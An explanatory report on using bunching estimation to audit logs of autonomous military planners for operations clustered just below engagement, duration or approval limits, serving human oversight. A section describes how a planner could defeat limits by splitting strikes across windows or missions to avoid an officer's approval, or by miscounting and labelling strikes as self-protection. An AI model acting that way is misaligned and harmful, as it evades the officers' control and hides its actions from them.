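# Bunching estimation as a test for autonomous military operations that stay just under their limits

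## Limits on autonomous operations and what clustering below them could mean

Bunching estimation, a statistical method from public economics, measures how strongly people or firms respond to a threshold in a rule, such as the income at which a higher tax rate begins. Economists compare the number of cases just below the threshold with the number expected if the distribution were smooth. A surplus suggests that the threshold changed what people did, or at least what they recorded. Analysts could in principle apply the same method to logs of military operations planned by software, using the limits on what the software may do as the thresholds.

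Suppose an army lets a program schedule drone strikes along a stretch of front, with a limit of twelve engagements in any six-hour window unless an officer approves more. After some months, an auditor draws a histogram of the number of engagements in each of the thousand windows logged. About 80 windows contain ten engagements, and around that point the number of windows falls by about six with each additional engagement. If that trend continued, about 68 windows would contain twelve engagements and about 62 would contain thirteen, but the actual counts are 130 and 20.

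The auditor cannot yet conclude that there was a breach, since each of the 130 windows obeys the rule. In an ordinary compliance check, the auditor would check whether an officer had approved each window above twelve and pass everything else, including the heap. The histogram also shows that about 60 more windows than expected stopped at exactly the permitted maximum. Chance is a poor explanation for a surplus of that size. The limit is the obvious explanation, but a drone team that always sets out with twelve munitions would produce a heap in the same place without any rule. Even if the limit did cause the heap, the auditor still has to find out how the records came to stop at twelve.

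In this report, an autonomous planner is software that chooses and schedules military actions within limits that people have set. A limit is the number in a rule above which an action is forbidden, needs approval or costs more. The running variable is the logged quantity to which the limit applies, here engagements per six-hour window. Threshold-hugging means recording values just below a limit (or exactly at it, where the rule permits that value) more often than would happen without the limit, whatever the reason. The term does not imply wrongdoing, because it covers an officer who cancels the thirteenth strike to comply with the rule as well as one who leaves it out of the log.

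### Limits in use and under negotiation

A bunching audit needs a numerical limit. A rule that restricts a weapon to radar stations may matter a great deal, but an operation can't be just under it. The table lists the kinds of limit that do provide a running variable. Its rules are illustrative, and the last column refers to a draft from the United Nations weapons talks described below.

| Kind of limit | Illustrative rule | Running variable | In the draft of December 2025 |
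|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 20 engagements per mission | Engagements per mission | Yes |
| Duration | At most four hours of autonomous operation | Minutes since a human authorised the mission | Yes |
| Area | No further than 10 km from the release point | Greatest distance reached | Yes |
| Rate | At most 12 engagements per six-hour window | Engagements per window | Not by name; number and duration together imply it |
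| Approval above a level | An officer must approve strikes with a predicted civilian toll above a fixed figure | Predicted toll per strike | Only indirectly, through a clause on changes to the mission |

Human planners have worked under approval limits too. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times in July 2003 that American air commanders in Iraq had needed the Defense Secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The running variable was an estimate of civilian deaths made before the strike, which is easier to adjust than a count of bombs dropped.

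There is little public evidence of limits in use for autonomous planners, partly because the systems are new. A planner that runs dozens of engagements under a quota is still mostly a future possibility. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely deployed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine hand control to software only for the last 500 metres of the approach.

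Since 2013, governments have discussed how to restrict such systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a 2023 report in which the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts advised states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. From 2024 the group worked on a draft, revising it from session to session. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. An autonomous planner that controls its own drones fits that description even if a human operator has set the target parameters, but software that only proposes a schedule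 for an officer to sign does not.

Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible for a system can anticipate and control its effects, partly by restricting the scale of the operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another clause would have prevented a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The draft gave no figures, so whoever authorises a mission would have to supply them.

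The group had agreed to this wording only provisionally, and it continued drafting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of June 2026, two draft reports and a final report. The July draft still contained specific measures for human judgement and control, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that level of detail. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the close of its September session, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deleted references, including those to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A participant from the Korean campaign group PEACEMOMO, writing in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간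 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, found specifics of human control deleted or weakened throughout. Neither account establishes whether the final report kept the list with duration, area and number of engagements, so the December wording is best taken as evidence of what states were once willing to write down.

Two of these changes bear directly on an audit. The reported text drops traceability, so nothing in it obliges a state to keep the records an auditor would need. But it also includes a sentence that Ireland and Norway pushed for. As OhmyNews quotes it, humans must judge which measures are needed to comply with humanitarian law, however they exercise control, and must put those measures into practice. The article's own example of such a measure is narrowing the zone and hours in which a drone may operate. A commander who follows this requirement could well set a numerical limit, though he would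 choose it himself.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States did not commit to binding rules. Mother Jones notes that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt such rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this.

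Until at least 2028, the limits that an auditor could test will almost certainly come from national orders and rules of engagement. Russia wants to keep it that way. Its delegate told the conference's preparatory committee that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript. Limits would then differ between forces, and an outsider might not know which value to check for bunching.

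### Real reduction, splitting and misreporting

For example, under the quota of twelve, the log records twelve engagements in a window when the planner would have carried out fifteen without a limit.

One possibility is a real reduction, in which the planner stays under the limit by doing less of what the limit restricts. For example, it drops three engagements and does not make them up later. The log correctly records the twelve that took place, and the army uses less force than it otherwise would have, as the officer who wrote the rule intended.

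Under splitting, all fifteen engagements go ahead, but the planner divides them so that each recorded operation stays within the limit. If a new window opens at 06:00, the planner can move three strikes from 05:50 to 06:10 so that they count towards the new window, which has room for them. The planner can also book them under a second mission number or pass them to a neighbouring unit with its own quota. Every log entry is accurate, and the day's total is the same as it would have been without the rule. But the officer never receives the request for approval that a thirteenth engagement would have triggered.

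The line between real reduction and splitting depends on the limit's purpose. If an officer wants fewer strikes, postponing them doesn't help, however long the delay. If the officer wants people to have time to review the results before the next strikes, a delay of five hours may be enough, but twenty minutes is too short. An auditor therefore needs to know the purpose of a limit to judge which delays defeat it.

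Misreporting means that the log records a value below the limit when the true value is above it, as when fifteen engagements took place but the log shows twelve. A person may have altered the entries, but the way the software counts engagements can also produce this result. Suppose the code counts strikes within thirty seconds of each other as one engagement. If strikes fall that close together equally often at all times, the recorded counts are generally lower, but no cluster forms at twelve. A cluster does form if the planner times strikes close together mainly when the quota is nearly used up. Software that searches for high-scoring schedules could produce this pattern without anyone having intended it.

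Exemptions could also produce clustering below a limit. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it understood paragraph 36(d) of the report to leave room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". An army that shared this view might not count self-protection engagements towards its quota. Each doubtful engagement that the software labelled as self-protection would then lower the recorded count by one, which would matter most in windows where the count had already reached twelve.

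Tax economists know the same three responses from income tax. If a higher rate begins at an income of 50,000 and a decorator is on course to earn 53,000, she can turn down the last job of the year, shift the income by invoicing in January or having her husband bill for it, or take the 3,000 in cash and not report it. In each case the tax office receives a return for 50,000, so all three responses add equally to the cluster at that income in a histogram of returns.

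Military limits differ from taxes in what they are meant to do. A government that sets a tax rate wants revenue, so economists count the job that the decorator turns down as part of the cost of the tax. An officer who caps engagements wants fewer of them, at least without approval, and only splitting and misreporting defeat that purpose. A large cluster just below the limit in a military log may therefore come from a limit that works very well, and an auditor who treated every cluster as evasion would accuse planners who had obeyed the rule.

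### From tax returns to other records

The method took its present form in three papers on income tax. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Emmanuel Saez studied American returns around incomes at which the tax rate on each additional dollar changes. He found a clear heap at the first such point of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. It came mostly from the self-employed, who have more control than employees over what they report. Raj Chetty, John Friedman, Tore Olsen and Luigi Pistaferri used Danish tax records in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (2011). They fitted a smooth curve to the histogram, leaving out the bars near the threshold, and measured the heap against that curve. Later researchers widely adopted this procedure. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*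 (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied Pakistan, where the whole tax bill jumped at certain incomes. They used both the heap below each jump and the hole in the distribution above it.

Other economists soon applied the method outside income tax. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found more car models than expected with fuel-economy ratings just on the favourable side of cut-offs in American policy. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the cluster of French firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin to apply. Both cases are closer to a military limit than income tax is, because a regulation sets the threshold and an organisation responds to it.

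No published study is known to have applied bunching estimation to logs of autonomous military operations, probably largely because outsiders don't have such logs. The argument that the method would work there has to draw on its theory, on audits in other fields, and on two arms control cases, one involving a treaty limit on the yield of nuclear tests and the other a treaty limit on the size of military exercises.

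## Why actions pile up at a limit

Bunching theory starts with people who choose an amount, such as how much to earn, by weighing the benefits of a little more against the drawbacks. When the terms change abruptly at one amount, people who would otherwise have chosen a range of amounts all choose that one. How many do so depends on what changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the net gain from each additional unit changes, from notches, where the total net gain jumps. Hard caps, which forbid everything above the limit, are rare in tax law but natural in military orders.

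### Kinks: each further unit costs more

Economists usually work with a simple model of a worker who likes take-home pay and dislikes effort. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, set it out in the standard form. A worker with earning capacity N who earns Y bears an effort cost of

N/(1 + 1/θ) × (Y/N)^(1 + 1/θ)

and keeps a share 1 − t of each unit of income. She goes on earning until the next unit of pay no longer covers the extra effort, which happens at

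Y = N(1 − t)^θ, or in logs, ln Y = ln N + θ ln(1 − t).

The elasticity θ is the percentage by which her income rises when the share she keeps rises by one per cent.

Suppose the tax rate rises from 20% to 30% on income above 50,000. A worker then keeps 0.70 of each unit above that point instead of 0.80, so the log of the share kept falls by d = ln(0.80/0.70), or about 0.134. With θ = 0.25, a worker who faced the higher rate on all income would choose a log income lower by θd, or about 0.033, which is roughly 3.3% less income.

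A worker who would have earned 48,000 never reaches the higher rate and changes nothing. One who would have earned 54,000 cuts back to about 52,200. One who would have earned 51,000 stops at exactly 50,000. She would want to earn more than that at the 20% rate she pays below the limit, but only about 49,300 at the 30% rate above it. The same is true of everyone whose log income without the kink would have been above the limit by no more than θd, which here means incomes from 50,000 to about 51,700.

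The excess mass is the number of people in that interval, which is the integral of the counterfactual density from k to k + θd, where k is the log of the limit. If 40 taxpayers would have fallen in each band of 100 near the limit, the heap contains about 17 bands' worth, or 680 people. Doubling θ would roughly double the heap. Saez used this proportionality to estimate the elasticity from the size of the heap, though economists dispute how far the data alone can support that estimate.

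A kink leaves no gap above the limit, because workers who would have earned more than 51,700 also earn a little less than before and fill the space that the bunchers left.

### Notches: crossing brings a one-off cost

Suppose instead that the tax rate stays at 20% but anyone who earns more than 50,000 owes a single charge of 1,000. A worker who earns 50,000 takes home 40,000. If she earns one unit more, she takes home about 39,000, and she must earn 51,250 to take home 40,000 again. Between those two incomes she would work more and take home less than at 50,000, so no optimiser should choose an income in that range, whatever her taste for work. Economists call such a range strictly dominated.

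The heap draws people from much further up than 51,250. To find the edge, look for the worker who is indifferent between stopping at the limit and staying at her best point above it. Write K for the limit, F for the charge and r for K divided by the income she would choose without the charge. Setting her utility at the two points equal gives

r[1 + F/((1 − t)K)] − r^(1 + 1/θ)/(1 + 1/θ) = 1/(1 + θ).

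With θ = 0.25 this becomes 1.025r − 0.2r⁵ = 0.8, so r is about 0.889 and the indifferent worker would have earned about 56,300. Earning that much would bring her about 4,000 more in take-home pay than stopping at 50,000, which is just enough to make up for the extra effort. Everyone who would have earned between 50,000 and 56,300 moves down to the limit. The 1,000 charge therefore moves people from as far as 6,300 above the limit, nearly four times as far as the kink does.

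These people leave a gap behind them. The shortfall there is the missing mass, and it should equal the excess mass at the limit if nobody drops out of the records. In real data the edge of the gap is gradual, because people differ in θ and the less flexible ones move only if they start close to the limit. But even workers with an elasticity of zero should leave the dominated range. Kleven and Waseem (2012) point out in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* that a notch, unlike a kink, therefore produces a heap even at zero elasticity.

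### People who stay where nobody should

Real tax records contain many people in dominated ranges. Some don't know the schedule, and others have fixed contracts or find adjusting too much trouble. Economists call these obstacles frictions. Raj Chetty, in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, measures frictions by the loss people tolerate when they fail to choose their best option. Kleven and Waseem, in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, use notches to measure them more directly.

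Kleven and Waseem divide the number of people observed in the dominated range by the number the counterfactual distribution predicts there. If the counterfactual predicts 50 people and 30 remain, 60% did not respond. The heap then contains only 40% of the people who would have moved without frictions, so dividing it by 0.4 gives its size without frictions. This correction is probably too small. People further above the limit gain less by moving, so smaller obstacles can keep them in place and the share who stay should rise. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the result as a lower bound. For an upper bound, they find where the observed distribution rejoins the counterfactual and assume that everyone between the limit and that point would move.

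Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), includes a version of the joint study of Pakistan's tax notches, based on about four million returns from the tax years 2006 to 2009. The table gives its main results for taxpayers who did not report income in round thousands, with the heap expressed as a multiple of the number of people expected in one narrow income band.

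| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Tax due on one more rupee at an income of 500,000 | 12,500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Heap just below the notch | 1.7 to 5.5 times one band | 0.3 to 0.8 times one band |
| Share who stay in the dominated range | 51% to 86% | About 90% |
| Elasticity after correcting for frictions | Mostly 0.05 to 0.25 | About 0.05 or lower |

Frictions hid most of the response, and without them the heaps would have been two to seven times as large among the self-employed and about ten times as large among wage earners. Part of the friction was simple misunderstanding. Around 15% to 30% of the people in dominated ranges had entered a tax figure that did not match their own stated income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a notch.

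Even so, the elasticities are small. The heaps came from the severity of the notches, since a taxpayer needs little flexibility to avoid a bill of 12,500 rupees for earning one more rupee. The earlier draft also covers a 2008 reform that in effect replaced the wage earners' notches with kinks. The heaps at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks.

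### From tax schedules to rules for planners

A military limit works as a kink if each unit past it carries a larger penalty for the planner than each unit below it. For example, an army might let the software schedule any number of engagements but double the scoring penalty for munitions used after the twelfth. The theory then predicts that operations will pile up at twelve engagements without leaving a gap at thirteen.

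The earlier quota of twelve engagements is a notch, because a thirteenth requires an officer's approval. Requesting approval takes time, and targets move in the meantime. Suppose the delay loses the planner the value of three engagements. The planner will then stop at twelve when it could usefully have carried out thirteen or fourteen, and request approval when it could carry out sixteen or more. The histogram should show a cluster at twelve and a gap just above it.

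In that example, 20 of the 62 windows expected at thirteen engagements remained. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem would have attributed that third to friction. An auditor of weapons needs more information to do the same, because the dominated range in the tax example can be calculated from money alone, whereas a thirteenth strike may be worth any delay if the target is a launcher about to fire. An auditor who has the planner's scoring formula can check whether the penalty for requesting approval exceeds the highest score that one engagement can earn. If it does, the planner should never have chosen thirteen engagements on its own, and each of the 20 windows needs another explanation, such as an officer who ordered the strike.

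Frictions should be smaller for software than for Pakistani wage earners, since a program accounts for any limit written into its constraints. Some frictions would remain. For example, drones may already be in the air when the count reaches twelve, or the program may run out of computing time before it finds a better schedule. No published data show how large these frictions are.

### The hard cap

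If the rule simply forbids a thirteenth engagement, the planner has no trade-off to make at the limit. Let W be the number of engagements that it would have carried out without the rule, and C the cap. The log then records

R = min(W, C).

A window records exactly C whenever W is C or more, so the share of windows at the cap is the share that would have reached exactly C without the cap plus the share that would have exceeded it. The excess mass is the second share, P(W > C).

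The heap is the same for any positive elasticity, because the cap can be treated as an extreme kink. As the tax rate above the limit approaches 100%, the share that a worker keeps approaches zero, its log falls without bound, and the interval θd grows until it covers every higher income.

The heap can be very large. If the downward trend in the example continued in a straight line to zero, 352 of the 1,000 windows would have contained thirteen or more engagements. A hard cap would move all of these to twelve, where 68 were already expected, making a total of 420 windows at twelve, compared with 130 under the approval rule.

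A hard cap gives the auditor less evidence than a notch does. At a notch, the auditor can check the heap below the limit against the hole above it, because the two should be about the same size. A working hard cap leaves nothing above it to observe. The missing mass is the entire upper part of the counterfactual distribution, which the auditor has to extrapolate from the windows below the cap. Comparing the excess with this extrapolated mass tests nothing. If the log contains a window above the cap, the auditor has found a breach or a recording error, which an ordinary compliance check would also have found.

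The heap also doesn't show how many engagements the planner would have carried out without the cap. A window that would have had thirteen and one that would have had forty both appear as twelve. If two forces have the same share of windows at the cap, removing it could therefore lead to a few more strikes in one and several times as many in the other.

The formula assumes that the windows are independent, which fails if the planner carries unfinished work forward. Suppose the cap is twelve, and without it the planner would carry out fifteen engagements in one window and ten in the next. If it abandons the surplus, the log shows twelve and then ten. If it postpones the surplus, the second window has thirteen engagements to carry out and also stops at twelve. One window with too much work then produces two entries at the cap, so the heap overstates the share of windows that would have exceeded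 the cap without the rule.

### Why an optimiser ends up on a binding limit

The heap at a hard cap needs no motive beyond the planner's ordinary task. A standard result in optimisation, complementary slackness, makes this precise. Suppose a program maximises a score f(x) subject to a limit g(x) ≤ C, where x is the schedule. Under the usual regularity conditions, the best schedule comes with a number λ, zero or positive, such that

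λ × (g(x) − C) = 0.

At least one of the two factors must be zero. If λ is zero, loosening the limit slightly would not raise the program's score. If λ is positive, the limit binds, meaning g(x) equals C. The value of λ is the rate at which the score would rise if the limit were loosened slightly.

For example, if the planner has fifteen worthwhile targets and a cap of twelve, it takes the twelve with the highest scores and stops. One more permitted engagement would add the thirteenth target's score. Nothing in the planner's formula gives it a reason to stop at eleven and leave a worthwhile target. When tasks use up the limit in uneven amounts, the planner can stop just below it. If a mission has used 225 of 240 permitted minutes and every remaining task takes at least 20, the planner stops at 225.

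This argument does not require the program to represent an auditor, a log or the purpose of the rule. A competent optimiser will operate close to any limit that stands between it and a higher score. Even a very large cluster of actions at the limit is therefore poor evidence of an intent to deceive.

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the result for systems that act over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most reward. The constrained form adds a second quantity, called cost, and limits its expected total. They show that if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, every best policy under the limit has an expected total cost equal to the limit.

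The proof shows that any permitted plan that leaves part of the budget unused can be improved by mixing it with the best unrestricted plan. For example, if the limit is an average of 12 engagements per window, a permitted plan might average 8 and score 100, while the best unrestricted plan averages 20 and scores 160. Using the unrestricted plan in a third of the windows and the permitted plan in the rest raises the average to exactly 12 and the score to 120.

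The theorem holds for the best of all possible policies. Fan and colleagues limit their claim to that policy because a neural network may be unable to represent it, or training may get stuck at a worse one.

### What trained systems do

Experiments only partly support the theory. Fan and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a navigation task with a limit on cost, the measure of unsafe behaviour. Their method, which pushes the policy towards the limit from either side, kept cost near the limit and earned the most reward. Two established methods kept cost well below it. This was a single task, and because their method was designed to push cost towards the limit, its result can't show that ordinary training would do the same.

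Other methods do tend to end up at the limit. The most common approach penalizes the limited quantity and adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays below. This pushes the policy toward the limit from both sides. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which programs learn from images, tested a method of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian, with several limits. The limited quantity followed the limit closely each time, and tighter limits led to lower rewards. The constant adjustment also made the quantity fluctuate, so the policy did not satisfy the limit consistently.

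Researchers have seen such behaviour for some years. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, a shared set of tasks with costs. Later work with it commonly set the cost limit at 25 per episode. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), reported costs that oscillated around the limit during training, more visibly for PPO-Lagrangian than for a rival method. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit to zero, methods that adjust a penalty on cost could no longer learn to earn a reasonable reward.

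Some designers deliberately keep their systems away from the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) observe in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training often becomes unstable near the limit, and they add an incentive to stay inside it that takes effect before the policy reaches it. A planner trained this way might show no heap at twelve even though the limit had shaped everything it did. The theory gives the strongest grounds for expecting a heap when software solves for the best schedule directly, and weaker grounds when software has learned its behaviour.

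Another obstacle to carrying these results over to a log is that the limit may apply to an average rather than to each window. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, notes that practical work in the field most often limits the expected total cost. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below 25, so one episode can have a cost of 40 if others are lower. A planner trained under such a rule could average exactly twelve engagements while individual windows ranged from five to twenty. The mixing example above behaves this way, since none of its windows needs to contain twelve engagements. Bunching in single windows requires a limit that applies to each window, so the histogram would show no heap here and the auditor would have to look for bunching in the averages.

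### Why uncertain outcomes leave a margin

A planner limited to twelve engagements can stop at exactly twelve because it can count them as it goes. It has less control over how long a mission lasts or how far a damaged drone drifts. If crossing a limit on either is forbidden or heavily penalized, the planner must aim below that limit to allow for unexpected delay or drift.

Suppose autonomous operation may last at most 240 minutes, and actual durations are normally distributed around the planned one with a standard deviation of ten minutes. A planner that is allowed to overrun in at most 5% of missions has to plan for about 224 minutes, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the limit. If it may overrun in only 1%, it has to plan for about 217. The recorded durations then form a broad hump around 224 or 217, and an auditor who examined only the last few minutes before 240 could miss the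 effect of the limit. If some missions are more predictable than others, their margins differ and the hump is wider.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how much the form of the rule can change the results. In a simulated driving task, two methods that restrict the average cost had mean costs of nearly 17, but costs above 50 in a tenth of episodes. A method that restricts the worst outcomes reduced the mean to about 1, but the 99th percentile was still 39. The paper's own method, which aims to satisfy the limit in almost every episode, had a mean of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero. Under these two stricter rules, task performance fell only slightly, from 2.91 to 2.72 and 2.81, and nearly all episodes lay far from any limit above zero.

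The margin disappears when a rule applies to a forecast, as the approval limit for American commanders in Iraq did. A planner under a similar rule has the predicted toll before it commits to the strike. Even if the actual toll is uncertain, the planner can adjust the time, weapon or aim point until the prediction just meets the limit. Limits on predictions should therefore produce sharper bunching than limits on outcomes.

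## Measuring the excess step by step

To measure a heap, an auditor has to estimate how many windows would have been there without the limit. The usual method is the curve-fitting procedure from the Danish tax study by Chetty, Friedman, Olsen and Pistaferri, which Kleven and Waseem extended to notches.

A small invented log illustrates the steps. It covers 2,000 six-hour windows, and the planner needs an officer's approval for more than 20 engagements in a window, so the limit is a notch. From 14 to 17 engagements and from 25 to 30, the number of windows falls by exactly four with each additional engagement. Real counts would scatter around such a trend. For 18 to 24 engagements, the table shows the actual number of windows and the number predicted by a straight line through the other counts.

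| Engagements in the window | Fitted count | Observed count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 84 | 92 | +8 |
| 19 | 80 | 110 | +30 |
| 20 (the limit) | 76 | 162 | +86 |
| 21 | 72 | 20 | −52 |
| 22 | 68 | 30 | −38 |
| 23 | 64 | 40 | −24 |
| 24 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

### From the histogram to the counterfactual

The auditor begins by sorting the windows into bins. Engagements are counted in whole numbers, so each number gets its own bin, but for a continuous running variable such as minutes of autonomous operation the auditor has to choose a width. Chetty and colleagues used bins of 1,000 kroner, and Kleven and Waseem bins of 100 rupees. Wide bins even out chance variation but can hide a narrow heap, while narrow bins contain few cases each, which makes the bar heights more erratic and the curve less certain.

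The auditor should also position the bins so that one ends at the limit. If a mission may last up to 240 minutes, a bin from 235 to 245 would combine the fullest part of the heap with the emptiest part of the gap, and the two would partly cancel. *Introduction to the bunching Package* (Mavrokonstantis, 2022) describes an R package that puts the threshold in the middle of its bin by default, though the user can put it at either end.

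Next, the auditor decides which bars the limit may have affected and leaves them out of the fit. In the invented log, the excluded range is 18 to 24. If the auditor excluded only 20 to 24, the inflated bars at 18 and 19 would pull the fitted curve upwards, lowering the estimated excess from 124 windows to 82 and raising the estimated missing mass from 124 to 136. A very wide range creates a different problem, because the curve then has to span a long stretch with no data to fit.

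The auditor then fits a polynomial to the remaining bars. In the usual form, the count in the bar at z is

C(z) = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + … + β_q z^q + δ(z) + error,

where δ(z) is a separate adjustment for each bar in the excluded window and zero everywhere else. The adjustments let the equation match the excluded bars exactly, so those bars have no influence on the polynomial. Dropping δ(z) gives the counterfactual count.

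The degree q sets how freely the curve can bend. Chetty and colleagues used a seventh-degree polynomial, and the default in Mavrokonstantis's program is nine. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) used degree three for American charities and degree five for household incomes. A stiff curve can miss a real bend in the distribution, which is then counted as excess mass. A very flexible curve fits chance variation at the edges of the window and may swing widely inside it.

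It is useful to check the estimate with polynomials of several degrees. At the Danish top tax, where workers keep about 30% less of each further krone, the estimated heap barely changed with the degree. At a lower cutoff, where they keep about 10% less, Chetty and colleagues found a heap of only 6% of the expected height in one bin, and it shrank to zero as they raised the degree. A stable estimate can still be wrong. Bertanha and colleagues give an example in which the polynomial fits perfectly outside the window but gives the wrong excess, because the true distribution has a different shape inside. If a similar unit had flown without the limit, the auditor could use its log instead of the polynomial.

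### Subtracting and balancing

The log contains 364 windows with 18 to 20 engagements, while the line predicts 240, so the excess is 124 windows. It contains 140 windows with 21 to 24 engagements, while the line predicts 264, so the missing mass is also 124 windows.

At a notch, the excess should match the gap. A kink leaves no gap, but it makes all the bars to the right of the window a little lower than they would otherwise have been, so a curve fitted through them is too low and the estimated excess is too large. Chetty and colleagues corrected this by raising those bars until the area under the curve equalled the number of taxpayers. The size of the shift and the excess depend on each other, so they repeated the calculation until both stopped changing. In a simulated kink, Mavrokonstantis finds that the correction lowers the estimated excess from 1.99 to 1.82 times the expected height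 of one bar, but raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.62.

Analysts also use the balance to decide where the excluded window ends. The lower edge of a heap is usually easy to see, but the gap above a notch fades gradually. Mavrokonstantis's program starts at the threshold and moves the upper edge to the right until the missing mass equals the excess. In the invented log, with the fitted line held fixed for simplicity, the missing mass would grow from 52 to 90, 114 and 124 as the edge moved from 21 to 24. An auditor who places the edge this way can't cite the balance as evidence that the windows moved from the gap to the heap, because the procedure guarantees the balance. The balance is a check only if the auditor sets the edge another way, such as where the observed counts rejoin the line.

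When the edge is set by another method, a difference between the missing mass and the excess can be informative. If the missing mass is larger, Marx recommends checking whether cases near the threshold have left the data. He studied American charities, which may file a simplified tax form if their income is below a threshold. Many charities reported incomes just under it, but he estimated that missing records, probably due to late filing or not filing, were at least as important. In a military log, a missing mass much larger than the excess could mean that some windows above the limit were never recorded.

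### Reading the size of the heap

A heap of 124 windows is proportionally larger in a short log than in a long one, so analysts divide it by the height of the counterfactual. Mavrokonstantis uses the height at the threshold, which here gives 124/76, or 1.63. Chetty and colleagues used the average height across the excluded window, which gives 124/72, or 1.72. Either is reasonable, but an auditor comparing two units has to use the same one for both. The normalized heap can differ widely between groups. At the Danish top tax threshold, it was 0.81 for all wage earners, 0.25 for single men, 1.79 for married women and 3.54 for schoolteachers.

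At a notch, the share of cases that moved is often easier to interpret. If the fitted line is right, 124 (47%) of the 264 windows expected at 21 to 24 engagements have moved. The share falls from 72% at 21 to 17% at 24, as the theory of notches predicts.

The auditor can also estimate how many engagements disappeared from the record by multiplying each difference in the table by its number of engagements and adding the results. This gives a shortfall of 286 engagements, or about 2.3 for each window that moved. The shortfall could come from real reduction, splitting or misreporting.

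The fitted line predicts 76 windows at exactly 20 engagements, and the histogram has 162. A window picked at random from that bar has a 53% chance of being one of the additional 86, but the histogram doesn't show which windows moved.

### How certain the excess is

Most bunching studies estimate the standard error with a residual bootstrap. The analyst takes the differences between the histogram's bars and the fitted curve, reassigns them at random to create many artificial histograms, and repeats the whole estimation on each. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error. For the Danish top tax, the estimated excess was 0.81, with a standard error of 0.05.

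Chetty and colleagues had records of the whole population, so they interpreted this error as coming only from a poorly fitting polynomial, not from sampling. In the invented log, the bars outside the window lie exactly on the line, so all the differences are zero and a residual bootstrap would give an error of zero.

An auditor with a complete log also has the whole population, but still needs to know whether chance could have put 124 more windows than expected below the limit. If windows are independent, the Poisson standard error of a count is roughly its square root. For the 364 windows at 18 to 20 engagements, that is about 19, so the excess is 6.5 standard errors. This calculation treats the fitted line as known. If the ten bars used to fit it had the usual chance variation, the prediction of 240 would have a standard error of about 10. The combined standard error would then be about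 22, and the excess would be 5.7 standard errors. The true error would be larger still if busy windows tend to follow busy windows, because 2,000 linked windows contain less information than 2,000 independent ones.

The usual methods become unreliable when a heap contains only a few cases. Huang (2026) found in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* that, for small kinks, the standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero whenever no case in the data bunches. If the true response is positive, the interval misses it in every such sample, so its coverage can't exceed the probability that at least one case bunches. When the expected number of bunching cases is one, that probability is about 63%, well below the nominal 95%.

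Huang's alternative starts from the share of cases exactly at the threshold and the share in an unaffected bin just below it. Exact binomial calculations give a range for each share that remains valid for very small counts. The method then adds an allowance, which the analyst has to supply, for how much the counterfactual could change across the unobservable stretch. The resulting ranges can be very wide. Huang tested the method only on simulated data. The method models a kink with cases exactly at the threshold, so an auditor would need to adapt it for an approval rule.

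### Heaps at round numbers

Limits tend to be round numbers, and people often record round numbers. If officers write down mission lengths from memory, a log will contain heaps at 180, 240 and 300 minutes whether or not a limit applies at 240. Part of the heap at the limit is then background mass that would exist without the rule.

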